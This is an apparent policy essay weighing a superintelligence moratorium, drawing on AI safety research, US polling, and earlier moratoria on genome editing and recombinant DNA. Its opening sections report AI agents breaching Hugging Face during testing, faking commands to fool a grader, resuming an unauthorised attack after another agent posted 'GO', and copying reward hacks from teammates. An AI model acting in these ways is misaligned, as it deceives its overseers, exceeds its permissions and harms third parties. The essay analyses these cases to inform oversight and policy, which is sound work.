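In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. He said this in July, before the investigators published their findings, some of which fit his description less well. In about 7% of the transcripts they studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the grader, but people rely on the same transcripts to find out what agents have done. Whether or not the agents were rebelling, OpenAI had lost control of them.

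OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. It also found that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but an unfamiliar kind of failure would be a harder test, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training.

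The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, though the Hugging Face incident was far more serious than most. Before that incident became public, METR had concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

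### How long a moratorium could wait

If these failures call for a moratorium, governments need to know how soon it must begin. METR mainly measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months by November 2026. At that rate the time horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with about threefold at the earlier rate.

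The best public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours. If a legislature needed 18 months to pass a moratorium and bring it into force, that horizon would grow to about 160 hours, or four working weeks, at the older rate. At the newer rate it would reach 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Because of this delay, legislators would be writing rules for systems far more capable than any they had seen.

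The pace may also be increasing because AI does more of the research. After more than eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was only 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

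Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

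There is good reason to doubt that extrapolation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If performance on real work were improving as fast as METR's scores, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 18 months. Naam finds that it is improving more slowly, which would make the lag longer. METR's own tests also found weaknesses in models' judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

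Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. The model could already do nearly everything in the test, and harder tests are expensive because people have to do the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

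A moratorium that began only when a test detected dangerous abilities could therefore begin too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could say only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, even though it had access to private data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Legislators could allow for such uncertainty by setting the trigger well below the level they fear, but that would also ban some safe, useful systems. If Naam is right, legislators have more time than METR's chart suggests, but they would need better measurements to know how much.

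### An experiment on how cheating spreads

During the Hugging Face incident, some agents took up goals from others. One had stopped because it reasoned that the attack was probably unauthorised, but it continued after another agent posted "GO". *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a milder version of this under controlled conditions. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

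Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test contained a wrong answer. Correct code would fail that test, and the instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

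Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating didn't always last, though. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

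The experiments covered 20,111 agents and six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Another team, whose work Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The results are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss serious failures, but weaker evidence about how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

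### An experiment on fixing failures

The best recent evidence for progress comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. They chose small open models that showed ten known failures, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's score on several safety benchmarks and tried again. The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

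For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents hadn't worked on. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because their best score came from about 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

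In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. After training on that data, the model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, close to the 72% that the released version scored after Anthropic's full alignment training.

These improvements were partial. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The agents doing the research also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, although Chen and colleagues caught these cases and none became a reported result. More importantly, the method needs a benchmark, so it can't fix a failure that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make experiments much slower. Alignment might then improve more slowly than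 capabilities.

### Stopping or learning by building

In the Hugging Face incident, one of the leading companies failed to keep today's models inside a test. Letting it build something far more intelligent seems reckless if developers won't learn to control stronger systems as fast as they build them. Chen and colleagues' results count somewhat against that premise, since agents found partial fixes within hours. METR's doubling time supports it, as does the worry that the hardest failures will be the slowest to study.

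OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have prevented the breach or caught it earlier. This makes the technical problem look easier, but it is also a reason to doubt that companies will use the safeguards they have. Better rules for testing might get companies to use them without a prohibition, if someone enforces the rules.

There is a lot of truth in the opposite inference, that people discover and fix such failures only by building and using AI systems. Few people would have predicted a message board with over a thousand AI users, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used exist because researchers had already seen or worried about the same failures in working models. A ban on all frontier AI ten years ago would have left today's safety researchers with very little to study.

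But learning from failures requires noticing them, and nearly eight weeks passed between the first agent's unauthorised internet access and the alert that exposed the attack. Cotra fears that future agents will hide their activity better and that developers may not get another warning this clear. The incident also began with a research model that the public had never used, and the harm to another company came during testing. That undermines the idea that governments could let companies build anything and regulate only what they release.

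Researchers can learn most of this without more capable models. Vaid used models that companies had already released, and the 2025 statement would not forbid such experiments. Dean Ball's objection that a ban would stop safety research is therefore strong only for research on systems close to the prohibited level, because the most important failures might not appear in weaker ones.

### From current systems to superintelligence

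Good behaviour in today's tests can't show that the safety condition has been met. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 84 cases, but if the cases were independent, that result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, about 42 agents would cheat in a group of 1,200, the number that used the message board in July. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 cases without cheating. Even then, the result would apply only to the same model in similar situations.

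The failures don't prove that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. In Vaid's experiments, whether agents cheated depended heavily on the model and on small details of the setting, so more capable models don't consistently behave worse. Better training might remove these particular failures long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Chen and colleagues' most relevant test has a similar limit. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on an index of general capabilities, at 156 and 158. People, or AI systems they trusted, would have to align a superintelligence across a much larger gap and recognise its failures without benchmarks from earlier models that behaved the same way. A superintelligence might also have ways to escape or gain power that no current model could use, so even a perfect record from current models would not test whether it would use them.

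## What polls and elections show about public approval

The evidence on public approval comes mostly from American polls, which show fairly clearly that superintelligence doesn't have strong public buy-in today. It is less clear whether most people want a legal ban, because their answers depend heavily on which other options the pollster offers.

### The poll released with the statement

FLI published a national poll alongside the 2025 statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, covers 2,000 US adults surveyed online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is very close to the statement's definition of superintelligence. The description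 also said that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

FLI's headline figure of 64% combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, while 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The pollster classed another 16% of answers as ambiguous, and a further 16% of respondents wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

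FLI's announcement made the result sound more one-sided than it was. It put support for "the current status quo of unregulated development" at only 5%, but FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives 5% as the share who chose "as quickly as possible". About 11% must therefore have chosen normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Max Tegmark, whom Hardin quotes, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes everyone who was ambiguous or unsure. The announcement also says that the 64% want to wait for "scientific agreement", whereas the pollster's summary mentions only confirmation, without specifying by whom.

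The people who answered "never" would presumably reject even a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe. The other 70% might approve if scientists agreed it was safe and the public believed them. That figure is an upper limit, because safety isn't the only objection. In the same poll, 65% thought that the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology was a good reason not to develop it.

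### How the wording changes the answer

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data because small changes in a question can shift the results. In every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap is harder to determine because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. When Pew offered one, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

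Questions about the pace of AI show the same pattern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The poll used a randomly recruited panel, which makes it one of the better sources. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same result from February, although Pew also let people say they were unsure.

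Other pollsters asked people to choose between two approaches. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) gave respondents an argument for each side. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey that asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers an Axios Harris poll that offered a choice between getting AI right and rushing at the risk of mistakes.

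| Poll | Choices | Too fast, or prefer caution | About right | Too slow, or prefer speed | Unsure or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64% | 27% | 8% | not offered |
| Pew, February 2026 | The same, plus "not sure" | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow down or speed up, with a reason for each | 47% | not offered | 24% | 29% |
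| Gallup | Keep safety rules or develop as quickly as possible | 80% | not offered | 9% | 11% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right or rush and risk mistakes | 77% | not offered | 23% | not offered |

Support for caution ranges from 47% to 80% in these polls. Part of the difference probably reflects a real change in opinion since January 2024, but the answer choices matter too. Few people will choose rushing and making mistakes, whereas Verasight told its respondents that faster development would make their lives better and their economies richer. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was about the same in Pew's poll as in AP-NORC's, so Pew's "not sure" option seems to have attracted mainly people who would otherwise have been content with the pace.

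Support for a ban varies at least as much. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports on an older survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. In FLI's poll, where people could also choose to wait for proof of safety, only 30% said "never". Support for a halt also varies with the options offered. When FLI asked about an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe as a separate policy, 64% supported it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options in September, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

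Supporters of pacing can therefore claim public support about as fairly as supporters of prohibition can. But the Quinnipiac and CBS News polls asked about AI development in general, most of which the 2025 statement would allow. Someone could reasonably want both to slow today's AI and to forbid superintelligence. A better poll would describe superintelligence and then ask respondents to choose among a permanent ban, a ban until the statement's two conditions are met, pacing, and no new limits.

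People asked about a ban should also be told what they might lose under it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Support for a ban on superintelligence might fall as much if people had to weigh it against slower medical progress. In FLI's poll, 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

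A prohibition could also cause the United States to lose ground to China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but it is unclear how they would rank this against safety (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). Ortutay and Sanders give a rough comparison in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said this about competing with China. The AI Policy Institute had earlier asked voters about the choice directly, in a poll reported by TIME. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to build one as fast as possible.

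### Fear of extinction

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI run from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. The highest comes from a Quinnipiac poll, in which 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The question asked only about a possible threat, which is easy to be concerned about. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents to another September poll saw at least a moderate risk.

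The percentages are still large, but well below 73%, when polls ask about what will happen. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race". Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely.

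Most Americans fear the misuse of AI more than loss of control over it. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A ban on superintelligence would address only part of the concern about misuse, since existing models would stay in use.

### Whose approval counts

Ipsos (2026), in "Global Attitudes on AI 2026", surveyed 32 countries and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a similar result from Gallup, which called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. So people don't necessarily become less afraid of AI as they get used to it.

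These differences matter because the public condition doesn't specify a country. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, while nearly 60% of people live in Asia. A worldwide majority vote would therefore depend mostly on countries where people are more excited. If every country had to approve, any country where people are nervous could block superintelligence.

These surveys can't show how a worldwide vote would go. Someone who is excited about AI because it helps with homework or farming may still object to a machine that outperforms everyone. In poorer countries, online surveys also tend to reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than average. FLI's detailed questions about superhuman AI would be worth repeating in India, Brazil, Nigeria and China before anyone draws conclusions about world opinion.

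### The 2026 midterm elections

Americans' worries about AI had only a modest effect on how they voted in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to "The 2026 Midterms and AI" by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that voters blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. But Congress could address all three issues without restricting superintelligence, so the campaign gave voters little chance to express a view on a ban.

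Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that pro-safety groups did well. FLI donates to Transformer's publisher, as Transformer disclosed in its article on the 2025 statement. The finding about votes is more credible because it doesn't help FLI's cause, but the finding about campaign groups deserves more caution.

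The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported in March that wealthy industry figures such as the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. These candidates did poorly, which suggests that money can't easily buy votes for AI, though some may have lost for unrelated reasons in a bad year for Republicans.

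Jain's survey helps explain why widespread fear of AI produced so few votes. Of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. That leaves only about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and named AI, so most of the 6% must have had other reasons to care about it. The survey came before the attack on Hugging Face in July, and the numbers may well have risen since.

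Voters who do care also have no obvious party to support. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. That may be changing, because fear of AI is becoming partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. The figures are now 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious.

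A partisan split could help pass a moratorium while Democrats control Congress, but it would also make the moratorium easier to repeal after the next change of power. For now, majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast (54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, according to an AP-NORC poll).

### Ways of measuring approval

A law based on the 2025 statement would need an official way to decide when the public had approved. Polls would be a poor way to do this, although they are quick, cheap and easy to repeat. Suppose true approval stayed at 58% and the prohibition ended as soon as one poll of 1,000 people showed 60%. Each poll would have about a 10% chance of reaching 60% through sampling error alone, so monthly polls would have about a 72% chance of ending the ban within a year. Whoever wrote the question would also have a great deal of power over the result.

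A referendum solves some of these problems because everyone can vote on the same published text after a public campaign, as Swiss voters did when they approved a moratorium on genetically modified crops. But a referendum usually offers only yes or no, so people who prefer pacing have to choose whichever is closer to their view. The United States also has no national referendum, and creating a binding one would probably require a constitutional amendment.

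Legislatures are better at writing the rules because they can hold hearings, consult experts and amend a proposal, but they are worse at showing what the public wants on a single question. A voter who cares mainly about prices or immigration may elect a representative who disagrees with them about superintelligence. Companies can also lobby a few hundred legislators much more easily than a whole electorate.

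A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen group of ordinary people who study a question, hear from experts and make recommendations. Ireland used one before it changed its abortion law. In 2017, after five weekends of meetings, 64% of the assembly's voting members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. In a referendum the following year, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, but the assembly's views were evidently still close to the public's.

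Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab tried something similar on AI in October 2023, in a "Community Forum" that it ran with Meta. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, considered what principles should guide AI chatbots. They answered a survey, read briefing materials, held discussions in small online groups, questioned experts and then answered the same survey again. Their view of AI became somewhat more favourable. In the United States, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by a few percentage points, to a narrow majority.

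That result suggests that informed citizens do not always become more cautious. But the forum was about chatbots, and Meta had an interest in the outcome. A discussion of superintelligence would cover extinction and the concentration of power, which could easily make participants more cautious. The experts and briefing materials would strongly influence the result, so both supporters and opponents of the ban would need to approve them.

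An assembly is also too small to prove national approval by itself. With 100 members, the margin of error is about ten percentage points even if everyone invited attends, and people who enjoy discussing policy are more likely to accept an invitation. Combining methods, as Ireland did, would probably be most convincing. An assembly could examine the scientists' evidence and help write the question, then the whole electorate could vote on it.

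### Is public opinion too shallow to matter?

Most people have spent little time thinking about superintelligence, and some of their answers contradict each other. In FLI's poll, an immediate pause was one of the three most popular policies among people who knew little about what AI can do, yet 39% of the same group supported unrestricted development. Some of them were probably agreeing with whatever the pollster proposed.

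However, opposition in that poll was higher among people who knew more about current AI capabilities. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge and grouped them by score. The share who thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after it is confirmed safe, was 49% in the lowest group, 64% in the middle and 72% in the highest. This is some evidence that ignorance doesn't explain the opposition, but it is limited because the test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who had read about AI's dangers was likely to score well. People who described themselves as advanced or expert, and people who used AI every day, tended to be more open to development.

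Opinion has also been fairly consistent. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported in January 2026 that six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in May. Including Pew and AP-NORC, four pollsters using different methods found clear majorities within a year. Figures in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* imply that about 49% thought AI was developing too fast in 2023, with 19% uncertain. When Pew later asked a question with similar choices, 63% said it was too fast. Concern has grown even though AI has not caused a real catastrophe. One commenter on thezvi's post about the 2025 statement had predicted that the public, tired of constant alarms, would ignore this one until that happened.

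Lifting the prohibition requires strong public buy-in, which people who are merely uneasy or undecided haven't given. Shallow or uninformed opinion is therefore a better reason to keep the prohibition than to lift it. The shallowness of opinion is a stronger objection to the claim that the public demands a ban now, because that claim holds only if people would still want a ban after hearing its drawbacks.

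### Could someone manufacture approval?

AI may become the best tool for changing people's minds about AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, so the systems affected what people did as well as what they told researchers.

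Secret persuasion seems to be much less effective than open persuasion. In "Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views" (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. It moved by 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

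The result is reassuring about the fear that a company could quietly adjust its chatbot to gradually persuade users to support superintelligence, but less so about an open campaign. If one in five adults had a conversation as persuasive as the one in the experiment, national opinion would move by about four points, assuming, generously, that the effect lasted and nobody argued back. People may also hold firmer views on human extinction than on an economic policy, or they may be easier to persuade because they have thought about extinction less.

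Opponents of superintelligence can use the same methods. FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and a chatbot could argue for a permanent ban as persuasively as against one. Persuasion is a legitimate part of referendum campaigns, but it becomes a problem when one side can spend far more on it, or when a chatbot persuades people with false claims that they have no time to check.

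A government could reduce these dangers by requiring chatbots to disclose who is paying for political arguments, giving both sides similar access to chatbots, and holding two votes a year apart, so that a temporary shift in opinion wouldn't be enough to win approval. These rules might work with today's models. They would be harder to rely on when developers say they can build a superintelligence safely and need public approval, because they would already have systems that argue better than any used in these experiments.

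## Earlier moratoria that depended on conditions

Scientists and governments have had to decide whether to end bans on other activities. Five earlier moratoria came with a condition or a date for ending them. They help test two common objections to the 2025 statement: that temporary bans become permanent, and that bans on useful technologies don't hold.

### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so the resulting child can pass the changes on. In December 2015, three years after scientists turned CRISPR into a practical editing tool, science academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The twelve organisers wrote in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that clinical use of heritable editing would be "irresponsible" until researchers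 had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". They said no proposed use yet met these criteria.

This is the closest precedent to the 2025 statement, and it was better drafted in some ways. It required consensus about a particular application, so the public could accept editing to prevent a fatal disease and still reject editing for height. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody used edited embryos for a pregnancy. The organisers also wanted clinical use "revisited on a regular basis". But they didn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed, and they couldn't enforce anything, though many countries already had their own bans.

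The public condition soon began to weaken. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) compared 61 statements on heritable editing from the preceding three years. By the count in its table, 48 encouraged public input but only five, including the summit's own, asked for societal consensus. A 2017 report by the US academies did not include societal consensus among its ten requirements for future trials. The German Ethics Council noticed that opinion was moving from forbidding heritable editing while its risks were unknown to allowing it once scientists had measured them accurately.

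In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the world learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had broken the moratorium by editing embryos to resist HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan. Several American scientists had known of his plans beforehand but raised no public alarm, so the breach stayed hidden until after the births.

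In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the summit's organisers condemned the experiment but said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Their criteria included "attention to societal effects", a much weaker requirement than consensus. Eighteen scientists from seven countries thought this was the wrong response, and in March 2019 they called in *Nature* for a moratorium of about five years, backed by national laws or regulations. They included major figures in the development of CRISPR, according to MIT Technology Review.

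Under the 2019 proposal, each country would eventually decide for itself. It would first announce its plans, preferably two years ahead, so that other countries could discuss them, and it would need broad consensus among its own people. Time reported that Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, supported the call. The proposal is more specific than the 2025 statement about whose approval counts, but it would suit superintelligence less well, because two years' notice doesn't help other countries much if they have no right to object.

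The US and British academies didn't adopt the moratorium. Their *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019) pointed to an international commission they were setting up to write standards, and agreed that broad societal consensus should come before any decision. But the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) again left consensus out of the minimum requirements, which were reasonable safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight. It called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and said of public debate only that it was important and hadn't concluded.

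In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes stronger legal bans, no funding or academic credit for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment. These organisations have a commercial reason for caution, since a scandal could damage public trust in the ordinary gene therapies that their members sell. AI companies' behaviour suggests that they have no comparable product that superintelligence would discredit.

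The moratorium is now under more pressure than at any time since 2018. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported that it had used a more precise method, called base editing, on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. It found no large deletions, but most of the embryos had cells with differing genomes. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, said the work may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American university labs. The work didn't break the 2015 conditions, which allowed this kind of research. Egli's team considers clinical use premature.

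Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Success would address the safety condition but not the condition of public consensus. That second condition, which dates from 2015, still has defenders. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, want the moratorium to last until "society reaches a consensus".

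Heritable genome editing faces a technical obstacle that resembles a problem in testing AI. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that scientists can test a few of an embryo's cells before a pregnancy, but these may not represent the rest, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025, after critics asked for wider consultation. A national meeting in October 2026 ended without a decision on whether to allow heritable editing.

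No country allows the practice, and 70 have laws against it, according to The Guardian (2026). Nobody has a clear duty to check whether the conditions have changed. The World Health Organization published a governance framework in 2021 and planned to review it after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no review by the end of 2025.

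### Recombinant DNA

Two of the twelve organisers of the 2015 summit, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, had helped start a much shorter moratorium four decades earlier. By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They often used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so some feared that a modified strain might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would add DNA from animal viruses.

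The experiments were to wait until scientists had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". The "or" made the condition much easier to meet, because good containment would be enough even if nobody knew how dangerous the organisms were. The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year, so the moratorium had a date by which somebody would reconsider it.

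About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that most of the research could resume under strict safeguards. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, these assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit. Riskier work also required bacteria weakened so that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could punish violations by withdrawing money.

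The National Library of Medicine says that scientists universally observed the moratorium. The later rules were harder to follow once money was involved. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. Experience soon suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines.

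Dean Ball could reasonably cite this case, because scientists learned that the work was safe partly by doing it. They began inside strong containment, with organisms so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and they would probably have had time to notice if they were wrong about one experiment. Developers could study systems well below superintelligence in the same way, but they couldn't weaken a superintelligence as scientists weakened these organisms.

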